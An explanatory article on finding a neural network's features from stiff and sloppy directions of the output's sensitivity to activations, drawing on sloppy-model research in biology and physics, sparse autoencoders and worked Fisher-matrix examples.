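# Finding a neural network's features from stiff and sloppy directions in activation space

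## What are stiff and sloppy directions, and why look for features without data?

A small change to a neural network's internal state along a stiff direction changes its output a lot, while even a large change along a sloppy direction may have very little effect. The terms come from research on scientific models with many adjustable parameters. In *Geometrical structure of Neural Networks*, Hayden and Alemi (2014) describe sloppy models as those in which "certain parameter combinations dominate the behavior", and they classify neural networks as sloppy based on two networks trained on handwritten digits.

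Earlier work on stiff and sloppy directions studied a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A newer proposal applies the idea to activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. If the output changes strongly when activations move along a few directions and barely changes along the rest, those few directions might represent the concepts the network uses. A researcher could then find them from the network's derivatives, without a large store of recorded data. No paper has tested the whole proposal, so the evidence has to come from several lines of work, most of which had other aims.

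### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It processes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation often has thousands of entries and is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per entry. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the most important activation is the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

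A feature is a unit of meaning or computation that the model itself uses. This definition is loose, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the field has no satisfying formal one. Researchers usually assume that each feature is a direction in activation space, and that the length of the activation along that direction gives the feature's strength. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), Levine cites a clear example from Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal in several chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. The activation's position along this direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting the direction turns refusal on or off.

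Many neurons, meaning single entries in the list, respond to several unrelated things instead of to one feature. Sometimes this happens only because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two features on two neurons and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

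The more troublesome cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, along directions that are not exactly orthogonal. Levine pictures five features in a plane, spaced evenly so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a measurement along either direction gives 1.31, because the other feature adds 0.31. A network can still function with this interference as long as few features are active at once. The number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room for features.

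The harm from interference also depends on which features are active. Shi and colleagues put three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When only one is active, the other two have negative readings, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes the error exactly. But when all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, so this state can't be distinguished from one with no features active.

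In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed small networks adopting such arrangements, but said it was unclear how much would carry over to real networks. The evidence in language models is still indirect, according to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Most of it is the success of the method that superposition inspired.

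### What a sparse autoencoder learns from

That method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Older techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of activations, cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. An SAE can. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text and stores the activations. An encoder turns each stored activation x into a much longer list f(x), whose entries go by the name of latents and are mostly zero. A decoder then adds up one dictionary direction per active latent, each weighted by its latent's value, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

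L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other is a penalty on the summed absolute sizes of the latents, and λ sets how heavy it is. The penalty pushes the SAE towards explaining each activation with few directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B and trained them on its activations over a corpus of educational web text. (Their final version penalises the number of active latents and ignores their sizes.)

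The formula doesn't include what later layers do with x. An SAE scores well if it describes activations compactly, and activations depend on both the model and the input text. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) base their objection on this in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish "features of the activations", which explain the statistics of a layer, from "features of the model", which the model's computations use.

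Their simplest example is a model that computes a function of two inputs, x and y. In the data, every pair (x, y) falls on a complicated curve, but the model never learned this and handles x and y independently. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may well think it important. The curve does not appear in the derivatives of the model's function, because they describe how the output changes when x changes and y stays fixed, even if the resulting pair never occurs in the data.

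In another of their examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE needs one active latent per object if it has a latent for each combination, but two if it has separate latents for colour and shape. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the four combinations, which the model does not use as units.

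A dictionary also cannot learn a feature that is never active in its training text. Sharkey and colleagues mention SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text that generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. This makes it harder to find rare or hidden behaviour in a model, since the available text may not evoke the behaviour of most interest.

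### Testing the model's response

The alternative is to change an activation along some direction and see how strongly the rest of the model responds. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, calls this "close to data-free". He wants to learn "what features the model learned, not which ones are in the data". The method still needs at least a few inputs to produce activations to perturb.

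*Finding features in transformers*, a 2026 research update, argues from superposition that a model should respond more to its features than to other directions. If features overlap, every active feature produces a little spurious signal along many others. The network has to suppress this noise or it will accumulate from layer to layer. A push in a random direction resembles the noise because it adds a little of every feature, so the network should damp it, while a push along one feature's direction resembles a real signal and should get through. This is a hypothesis, and the whole approach depends on it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, reported early support from a comparison in the language model GPT-2, though Heimersheim came to doubt that comparison within months.

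For very small pushes, calculus gives the response in every direction at once. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, and change them by amounts a and b. A natural measure of the effect on the output is the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. It is the extra surprise, on average, of an observer who expects the new probabilities while the tokens follow the old ones, and its unit here is the nat. With no change the divergence is zero, which is also its minimum, so the leading term for small changes is quadratic. Suppose that at some activation it comes to

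KL ≈ ½ (50.5a² + 99ab + 50.5b²)

Moving either neuron alone by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.25 nats. A step of the same length that raises both neurons equally changes it by 0.5 nats, and one that raises the first while lowering the second changes it by only 0.005.

The changes with an effect of exactly 0.005 nats form an ellipse centred on the original activation. The ellipse extends only 0.01 from its centre in the direction where both neurons rise together, but 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The first direction is called stiff because a tiny step along it has as much effect as a step ten times as long along the second, which is called sloppy. Neither direction lines up with a single neuron, so inspecting the neurons one by one would have suggested that both matter equally and missed the difference between the two directions.

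The coefficients in the formula form the sensitivity matrix, with 50.5 in the two diagonal entries and 49.5 in the other two. The axes of the ellipse lie along the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning. The stretch factors are its eigenvalues, here 100 for the stiff direction and 1 for the sloppy one. The length of each axis is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so a hundredfold difference in sensitivity makes the ellipse only ten times as long as it is wide. A real layer with thousands of dimensions has an ellipsoid with thousands of axes, which can be interpreted the same way.

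Some researchers start instead from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that describes how a small change at one layer alters a later layer or the output. It maps a small sphere of changes at the earlier layer to an ellipsoid at the later one. Its singular vectors pair orthogonal directions at the earlier layer with orthogonal directions at the later one, ranked by how much the matrix stretches them. If we measure change at the later layer by ordinary distance, the singular vectors at the earlier layer are the eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix, and each eigenvalue is the square of the corresponding stretch.

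An example from Chughtai and Bushnaq shows the appeal of this approach. Ten hidden neurons jointly approximate the function x², and the next layer uses a single combination of them. The other nine dimensions of the layer are by-products. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect that an SAE trained on the ten activations would find directions that probably did not include the combination the next layer uses. The sensitivity matrix for this layer has exactly one eigenvalue above zero, and its eigenvector is that combination. They consider the example too easy, since anyone could find the combination in the weights. Their realistic version has 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups, and a list of eigenvectors is no longer enough to identify the features.

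### Three different claims

"Stiff directions reveal features" can mean at least three things: that stiff directions matter to the output, that a person can interpret them, or that the leading eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix are the model's own features. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

For small steps, stiff directions matter to the output almost by definition. Picozzi (2026) checked this in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* by comparing the change predicted by the quadratic formula with the measured change, for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt across 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The definition doesn't determine how unequal the directions are, and if the ellipse is nearly a circle,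 no direction is much stiffer than the others. With larger pushes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found up to a 70-fold difference in sensitivity between the least and most responsive directions they tried. Which steps count as small also depends on the choice of activation coordinates, and Picozzi points out that these can be stretched without changing the model's outputs.

Whether stiff directions are interpretable depends on what people can recognize as well as on the model. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. A direction could shift the next-token probabilities a lot and still fail that test, for instance by making a jumble of unrelated words more likely. Checking a direction requires looking at the texts on which it is active, or adding it to the activation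 and reading what the model writes. Even a good result would reveal little about how the model works. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that a transformer with random weights, which has learned no concepts, can score similarly to a trained one.

The strongest claim by far is that the leading eigenvectors are the model's features. One reason to doubt it is that eigenvectors of a sensitivity matrix can always be chosen orthogonal, while features in superposition cannot all be orthogonal. For example, two neighbouring features in Levine's pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the output responds equally to the squared reading along each, the sensitivity matrix has eigenvalues 1.31 and 0.69. The stiffest direction, with eigenvalue 1.31, points exactly halfway between the two features, and the other eigenvector is at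 right angles to it. Neither feature is an eigenvector, even though the matrix describes the model's response perfectly.

Steering experiments also do not settle whether the eigenvectors are the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered a model towards the poor end of a wealth direction and got stories about poverty, but they warn that this kind of steering does not by itself show that a direction is a feature. Shi and colleagues likewise treat recovering a direction and showing that intervening on it changes behaviour as separate levels of evidence. A direct test would compare the eigenvectors with the true features, but nobody has a list of those for a language model. So far the comparison is possible only in toy models, where the features are known from the start.

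## What did research on sloppy models find about sensitivity?

The terms stiff and sloppy come from a model of how a rat cell passes on the signal from a growth factor, which Kevin Brown, James Sethna and colleagues developed in the early 2000s. The model had 48 parameters, many of them reaction rates that are very hard to measure in a living cell. They fitted all 48 together to 68 data points from 14 experiments, but the 95% confidence interval of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Although the fit had failed by ordinary standards, the model made tight predictions about experiments outside the fit, and later measurements confirmed some of them.

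The model could do this because its behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very weakly on most others. The data fixed those few combinations and left the rest almost free. The eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix were also spaced about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each combination mattered less than the one before it by a roughly constant factor. The group called this pattern sloppy.

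### Spectra that span many decades

To find out whether the cell model was a special case, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of circadian rhythms, metabolism, cell division and signalling. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they computed how much the simulated time courses of all its molecules changed when the parameters moved away from their published values. They used the logarithms of the parameters, so that a 10% change in the rate of a fast reaction counted the same as a 10% change in the rate of a slow one.

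All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the ellipsoid's longest axis was more than 1,000 times as long as its shortest. The eigenvalues were again spread about evenly on a log scale, with "no well-defined cutoff" between the important combinations and the unimportant ones. If the spectrum of a network's activations looked the same, the number of "stiff" directions would be arbitrary, and so would any count of features based on it.

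The eigenvalues of such models can span a wide range even without a mix of fast and slow processes. When Gutenkunst and colleagues set all the concentrations and rate constants in the growth-factor model to 1, its eigenvalues still covered five decades (factors of ten).

Models of interatomic forces, particle accelerators, insect flight and power grids have similar spectra. The eigenvalues can span much more than a factor of a million. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) studied a 20-parameter model of the neurons that drive a crab's feeding rhythm and found eigenvalues spanning a factor of about 10^10. Some combinations of parameters could therefore vary 100,000 times as much as others and have the same effect on the rhythm.

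The most encouraging evidence that stiff directions can be meaningful comes from physics. Machta and colleagues (2013) studied particles that hop at random between neighbouring sites, with a separate parameter for the rate of each kind of hop. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) recounts that all these rates matter after a single time step. After many steps, however, the stiff directions correspond to the total number of particles, their average drift and their diffusion constant, and everything else about the hops becomes sloppy. These three quantities are the ones in the standard diffusion equation. A similar analysis of a model of magnetism recovered the parameter combinations known to be relevant at large scales. In both cases, though, physicists could recognise the right answer because they already knew it.

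### Two decaying exponentials

The field's standard small example is a sum of decaying exponentials, such as the total radioactivity of a sample that contains two isotopes:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

Suppose that the decay rates θ₁ and θ₂ are 1.0 and 1.1, and that we observe y at times 1 and 2 with equal noise. The model predicts 0.701 and 0.246. The Jacobian contains the derivative of each prediction with respect to each rate:

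| | per unit of θ₁ | per unit of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y at time 1 | −0.368 | −0.333 |
| y at time 2 | −0.271 | −0.222 |

For a model with Gaussian noise of size 1, the sensitivity matrix is JᵀJ, the Jacobian multiplied by its own transpose. This is also the model's Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily data could distinguish two nearby settings of the parameters. Here its diagonal entries are 0.209 and 0.160 and its off-diagonal entries are 0.182. The eigenvalues come to about 0.37 and 0.0002, a ratio of more than 1,800. (Halving the noise would multiply both by four and leave the ratio unchanged.)

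The stiff eigenvector, (0.75, 0.66), is roughly the sum of the two rates, and the sloppy one, (0.66, −0.75), is roughly their difference. This is because the two columns in the table are almost proportional. Both rates affect the data in nearly the same way, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other.

Finite changes to the rates affect the predictions as the eigenvalues suggest. If we raise both rates by 0.05, the predictions fall from 0.701 and 0.246 to 0.667 and 0.223. If we instead raise the first rate by 0.05 and lower the second by 0.05, so that both equal 1.05, the predictions fall only to 0.700 and 0.245.

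If the instrument has an error of 0.01, the measurements are also consistent with rates of 0.87 and 1.27, which predict 0.700 and 0.254, even though the gap between these rates is four times the true one. The wrong rates still predict y at time 1.5 accurately, giving 0.420 instead of the true 0.415. This is because the new prediction depends on nearly the same stiff combination of rates as the old data, which determined that combination well.

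The growth-factor model behaves the same way on a larger scale. One of its predictions depends on 24 of its parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that a biologist who measured those parameters one at a time would have to get each to within 25% to match the precision of the original fit. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were known to within 25%. This is because the stiff combinations involve almost all the parameters. They concluded that modellers should worry much more about predictions than about parameter values.

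"Sloppy" refers only to the ratios between eigenvalues, so a sloppy direction can still be measurable if the data are good enough. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, give the example of the standard cosmological model, which is sloppy although observations of the cosmic microwave background are precise enough to determine all its parameters. However, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, show that experiments chosen to measure sloppy parameters precisely may make details that the model leaves out important, so that the model no longer fits.

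### The model manifold

Eigenvalues describe only small changes around one setting of the parameters. To study the whole model, researchers collect the predictions it makes at every possible setting and treat them as a geometric object called the model manifold.

For the two exponentials, each pair of rates gives one point in a plane, with y(1) on one axis and y(2) on the other. As the rates run from zero to infinity, the points fill a thin sliver with three curved edges, about 2.8 units long and at most 0.35 wide. The two rates are equal along the first edge. Along the second, one rate is infinite, so its exponential vanishes. Along the third, one rate is zero, so its exponential is constant.

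A model with more parameters and more observations has a manifold with more dimensions. Researchers measure the manifold's widths by starting at the best fit and following geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines on a curved surface, until they reach an edge. The widths usually shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. Transtrum and colleagues call this shape a hyperribbon because its widths differ greatly, like the length, breadth and thickness of a ribbon. Unlike the eigenvalues, the widths do not depend on how researchers label or scale the parameters.

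The hyperribbon shape explains how a model with dozens of unknown parameters can predict well. The model's predictions can vary a lot in only a few directions, and a modest amount of data is enough to locate the model along them. In the other directions, the whole manifold may be thinner than the measurement error, so it makes little difference where the true parameters fall along them.

Quinn and colleagues also review a proof that many models must have this shape. For example, a prediction that varies smoothly with time might be written as a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, with no coefficient larger than 1 in size. If t stays between −T and T, with T below 1, the terms after the first N add at most T^N/(1 − T), which is about 0.002 for T = ½ and N = 10. So even if a model that meets these conditions has a thousand parameters, its predictions can vary in only about ten ways that are noticeable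 at that precision. The full proof bounds the widths, which fall geometrically.

### Why the eigenvectors are not mechanisms

Gutenkunst and colleagues looked for stiff eigenvectors that each pointed to an important part of the system, but mostly did not find them. The eigenvectors tended to contain sizeable contributions from many parameters, with no obvious theme, and the researchers describe them as "relatively random". Part of the reason is mathematical. When two eigenvalues are close together, a tiny change in the model can rotate their eigenvectors into each other. A stiff eigenvector can also include arbitrary amounts of unimportant directions, since adding them hardly changes the model's behaviour.

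Bauer and colleagues warn that having many sloppy directions in a gene network doesn't mean an organism can do without any particular gene, because the sloppy directions are not aligned with genes.

The eigenvectors also change with the parameter values, even when the formula and observation times stay the same. With rates of 1.0 and 1.1, the stiff direction is close to the sum of the rates. With rates of 1.0 and 3.0, it is (0.996, 0.094), which is almost entirely the slower rate, because the faster exponential has nearly decayed to zero by the first observation.

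The most serious difficulty is that the eigenvectors depend on the choice of parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that switching a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column in the matrix by 1,000, which changes the eigenvalues but not the predictions. In the two-exponential example, measuring the sloppy combination in units 43 times as large would make the two eigenvalues equal, leaving no stiff direction. In general, a linear change of parameters can turn the matrix into any other positive definite matrix. Activations have a similar problem.

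Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that sloppiness is not just an artefact of the chosen parameters. Experiments and evolution both act on the actual binding strengths and reaction rates, so they consider those the natural parameters for a biological system. This is a reasonable defence of the spectra, but it requires a reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and that reason cannot come from the eigenvectors.

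### Following a sloppy direction to the edge

Researchers in this field did find a way to extract simple mechanisms from complicated models, and it starts at the opposite end of the spectrum from the stiff directions. The manifold boundary approximation method, which Transtrum and Peng Qiu introduced in 2014, removes one parameter at a time:

1. Find the sloppiest combination of parameters.
2. Follow a geodesic in that direction until it reaches an edge of the manifold.
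3. Work out which limit the edge corresponds to, and write down the simpler model that holds there.
4. Refit the simpler model to the behaviour of the original, and repeat.

For rates of 1.0 and 1.1, the nearest edge is where the two rates are equal. The model there is 2e^(−θt), which has one parameter, and setting θ = 1.05 reproduces both original predictions to within about 0.001.

On the growth-factor model, this procedure reduced 48 parameters to 12 and 29 differential equations to 6, and the smaller model could still fit the same data and make the same predictions. At first, the sloppiest eigenvector was an uninterpretable mixture of parameters. As the geodesic approached the edge, the mixture rotated until only two parameters remained, a reaction rate k and a constant K that sets where the reaction saturates. Both were growing toward infinity with their ratio fixed. In that limit the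 term k[A][B]/(K + [A]), where [A] and [B] are concentrations, becomes (k/K)[A][B], so the single parameter k/K replaces k and K. Later steps combined more parameters, and one of the final 12 is made by multiplying and dividing seven of the originals.

The readable combination therefore appeared only at the edge of the manifold, far from the starting point, and was hard to predict from the eigenvector at the best fit. Quinn and colleagues note that a useful simplification sometimes lies in the manifold's interior, where the current method would miss it. This can happen when an interaction that could be positive or negative is exactly zero. Related tools are still in use. For example, *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) uses stiff and sloppy directions to prune formulas that a computer has fitted to data.

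### Does sloppiness explain why science works?

Transtrum and colleagues use these results to make a much larger claim, that people can understand a complicated world because its large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of microscopic details. Macroeconomics, for example, would be hopeless if the economy depended on what everyone ate for breakfast.

In *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023), the philosopher David Freeborn says he thinks sloppiness is at best a partial explanation of why science succeeds. He agrees that a simple model of a sloppy system can succeed, and will keep succeeding even if scientists turn out to be wrong about the sloppy parameters. But this only replaces the question of why science succeeds with the question of why so many systems are sloppy. It also offers no protection if the true theory has a form that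 nobody has thought of.

The programme's best answer, the proof about smooth predictions, had already been published. Freeborn grants that it helps, but asks why real systems should meet its smoothness conditions. Some sloppy models, including the model of magnetism, also fall outside the proof's assumptions because they predict probabilities. Transtrum and colleagues themselves suggest that there may be a selection effect, in which scientists choose to study subjects where their brains can see patterns. Freeborn's question about smoothness seems to be a fair one, because the proof shows only that smoothness is enough to produce sloppiness. How much of the world is smooth in the required sense is a separate empirical question.

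Another of Freeborn's arguments bears more directly on features. The reduced growth-factor model replaces a chain of four reactions with a single step that has a single rate. This rate has the same value in both models, but it looks like the speed of one reaction in the reduced model and summarises several reactions in the full one. A stiff combination can therefore be real, in the sense that every adequate model must get it right, and still have no interpretation apart from the rest of the model.

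### Deep networks

Hayden and Alemi's two networks trained on digits were an early sign that neural networks are sloppy in their parameters. Bauer and colleagues studied this in more detail in ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. They trained it until it correctly classified every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They estimated the Fisher matrix of its parameters from 1,500 images.

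The spectrum has a handful of large eigenvalues, as many as there are classes, followed by a long tail that is almost even on a log scale across many thousands of dimensions. The tail developed during training, as medium-sized eigenvalues gave way to small ones. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network had to memorise a random class for each picture, the network again reached a perfect score, but medium and large eigenvalues became more common. The same network can therefore have quite different spectra depending on what it has to learn.

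The stiff directions may match the classes because the classes are the network's outputs and the matrix measures how sensitive those outputs are. The number of stiff directions alone doesn't show whether the network represents intermediate concepts such as fur or wheels.

Evidence on parameter sensitivity is more limited for language models. Much of it concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which equals the Fisher matrix when a network fits its data perfectly. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the full Hessian of a very small GPT trained on a simplified Shakespeare task. The largest eigenvalue is about 217, and most of the others are near zero. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated spectra for models with up to 100 billion parameters. They found that a common shortcut, which ignores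 interactions between blocks of the network, can give errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

Their warning also applies to *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026), which finds that the Hessian eigenvalues of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters stay below a power-law curve, but sets all interactions between layers to zero in the calculation. A power law also differs from the pattern in the biology models, because its eigenvalues fall by a fixed factor each time their rank doubles, while the biological ones fall by a fixed factor at every step. Both kinds of spectrum have many small eigenvalues, and people often call both sloppy.

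*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) traces the sloppiness of deep networks to the task they are trained on. Limited flexibility, which explains sloppiness in smooth models, can't explain it in deep networks, because a large network can fit even random labels. The paper builds on an earlier experiment that followed the predictions of many different networks during training on CIFAR-10. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, yet their paths all lay close to the same thin surface, and 50 dimensions were enough to preserve 98% of the structure of the distances between them.

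Linear models trace out a similar surface, and their mathematics is tractable. Let r be the list of a linear model's errors on its training examples, K the matrix of correlations between the inputs, and α the step size. Each training step turns r into (I − αK)r, where I is the identity matrix. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ per step. If the eigenvalues of K fall geometrically, the model learns a few directions quickly and the others hardly at all. For example, with α = 0.5 and eigenvalues 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, ten steps leave 0.1%, 13%, 48%, 78% and 90% of the error in the five directions. The predictions move a long way in the first two directions and progressively less in the others, which produces a ribbon.

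Mao and colleagues find that three things control the shape of the ribbon of predictions that networks pass through in training: how fast the eigenvalues of the data fall, how large the initial weights are compared with the true ones, and how long training lasts. They also show that real images, text and sounds have eigenvalues spread nearly evenly on a log scale. The derivation is for linear models, and this ribbon differs from the Fisher spectrum of one finished network. But the result fits well with the shuffled-label experiment, where the images stayed the same and only the task changed.

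*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives a different kind of explanation for why trained networks typically have a large bulk of Hessian eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. It derives this pattern by treating the network as a slightly disturbed version of a nearby, highly symmetric one. The symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or exactly equal, and the disturbance splits them into clusters. The two accounts are compatible, since changing the data is one way to reach the symmetric case.

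### From parameters to activations

All of these results concern a network's parameters, which are the same for every input, whereas its activations are computed anew for each one. Some of the findings also hold for activations, but others do not.

The algebra of sloppy models also applies to activations, because the derivatives in JᵀJ can be taken with respect to an activation's entries instead of a model's parameters. The eigenvectors can still mix unrelated things and depend on the choice of coordinates. The matrix also changes from point to point, so each activation has its own eigenvectors.

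The parameter spectra do not carry over to activations, so researchers have to measure activation spectra separately. The parameter matrix of ResNet20 adds up contributions from all the images, so it can have thousands of eigenvalues above zero. For a single image, the ten class probabilities can change in only nine independent ways because they must sum to one, so at most nine directions at any hidden layer can have an eigenvalue above zero, whatever the network has learned. A language model has a much higher limit because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but its activation spectrum is still a different object from its parameter spectrum.

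The smoothness proof also has no direct counterpart, because it relies on measuring the same system at many values of a control such as time. The manifold boundary method is even harder to transfer. Taking a reaction rate to infinity leaves a simpler model of the cell, but taking an activation to infinity doesn't change the network and only gives it an internal state that no text would produce.

Mao and colleagues' result is another reason to doubt that using derivatives instead of stored activations would avoid dependence on the data. If a trained network's sloppiness comes largely from its task, its derivatives may reflect the statistics of the training set. A researcher who used only derivatives might then still recover some of the data's structure along with the model's own.

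## How is the output's sensitivity to an activation computed?

In the two-exponential example, the sensitivity matrix was JᵀJ because the predictions were plain numbers with equal noise. A language model predicts a probability for every token, and the same shift in its final layer can change those probabilities a lot or very little, depending on their current values. The calculation for activations therefore needs a second matrix alongside the Jacobian. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the combined matrix for transformers and calls it the pullback Fisher metric, because it carries the output's Fisher information back to a hidden layer.

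### From an activation to the prediction

The vector h is the activation of the last token in a prompt at some middle layer. The remaining layers turn h into a final vector. The model then computes a logit for each token i by taking the dot product of the final vector with the unembedding row wᵢ, a fixed vector for that token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives the predicted probabilities pᵢ.

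A small change dh affects the prediction as follows:

1. The final vector moves by about J dh, where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers.
2. The logit of token i therefore changes by δᵢ = wᵢ · J dh.
3. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is log(Σ pᵢ e^δᵢ) − Σ pᵢ δᵢ. This holds exactly for any softmax.
4. When the δᵢ are small, that expression is about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability.

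In matrix form, half the variance is

KL ≈ ½ dhᵀ G dh, with G = Jᵀ H J

Here H = Σ pᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ is the covariance of the unembedding rows wᵢ under the predicted probabilities pᵢ, and w̄ is the average row under the same probabilities. The stiff directions at h are the eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues.

The variance in step 4 is zero for a change that raises every logit equally. Such a change leaves the probabilities the same, since they depend only on differences between logits. The variance is also small when the model is almost certain of the next token, because nearly all the weight then falls on a single δᵢ. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about image classifiers, using the same kind of matrix to measure how badly a small change to an image can disturb the classification. It also stresses that the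 weights are the model's own predicted probabilities. Computing G at an activation therefore requires an input, but not the correct answer for it.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence doesn't matter for small steps. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives the same quadratic formula for a model's output layer, putting the new probabilities before the old ones.

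Wang and colleagues show that G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix for the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, whichever token is correct. In optimisation, people often use this matrix in place of the Hessian of the loss. It leaves out the second derivatives of the final vector with respect to h.

Leaving out the curvature is an approximation for the loss, but Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that G is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence at a step of zero. The divergence has its minimum there, so it grows with the square of the shift in the final vector. Curvature adds only a second-order term to that shift, which changes the divergence only at third order.

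If A is the Jacobian of a layer and G is the sensitivity matrix just after it, the matrix just before it is AᵀGA. Wang and colleagues use this to bound how much a layer can increase the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For example, a layer that stretches some directions 10% more than others can multiply this ratio by at most 1.21. Twenty such layers could multiply it by 45, although their stretches may cancel.

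### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens, A, B and C, and gives each a probability of one third. The layer of interest has two neurons. Raising the first neuron's activation by one unit changes the three logits by (3, −3, 0), and raising the second's changes them by (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). These two lists are the columns of the logit Jacobian, which combines J with the unembedding rows.

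Each list averages to zero, so its variance is the mean of its squares:

- first neuron: (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6
- second neuron: (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02

The covariance between the lists is (0.3 − 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0, so G has 6 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 6 and 0.02, and in this unusually simple case its eigenvectors point along the individual neurons.

The formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 6 × 0.1² = 0.03 nats for a step of 0.1 along the first neuron, and 0.0001 nats for the same step along the second. We can check the first figure by computing the divergence exactly. The step changes the logits by (0.3, −0.3, 0) and moves the probabilities from one third each to about 0.437, 0.240 and 0.324. The exact divergence is 0.0298 nats, or 0.0293 with the two distributions in the opposite order.

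According to the formula, a step along the second neuron must be 1.73 units long to change the output by 0.03 nats, which is about 17 times as long as the step along the first. The exact change is 0.0281 nats if the neuron's activation rises and 0.0315 if it falls. A quadratic formula cannot reproduce this asymmetry because it always gives the same value for a step and its opposite.

The sensitivity depends on the probabilities as well as the Jacobian. If the model gave A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each, the first neuron's variance would be 0.44 instead of 6, even with the same two columns. An activation can therefore have a large effect on the logits but little effect on a confident prediction.

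### How accurate is the formula?

Picozzi tested the formula on real models in 99 comparisons, and the median ratio was 1.000. The models came from six families and had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi changed their activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. He computed ½ dhᵀ G dh before each change and fitted no scale factor afterwards.

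Picozzi deliberately used small steps, described as the "coarsest resolved local steps", so the test covers only the range in which a local formula should work. The agreement is good evidence that the derivation holds in real transformers and that the derivatives were correct, but it isn't good evidence that the formula still works farther from the original activation.

The steps in such a test also can't be arbitrarily small. If the logit changes have a spread of 0.001, the divergence is only about 0.0000005 nats, which is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic these models usually run on. In a related steering test in the same paper, the measured benefit of using G fell from 92% to 76% of the predicted benefit as the requested change grew tenfold.

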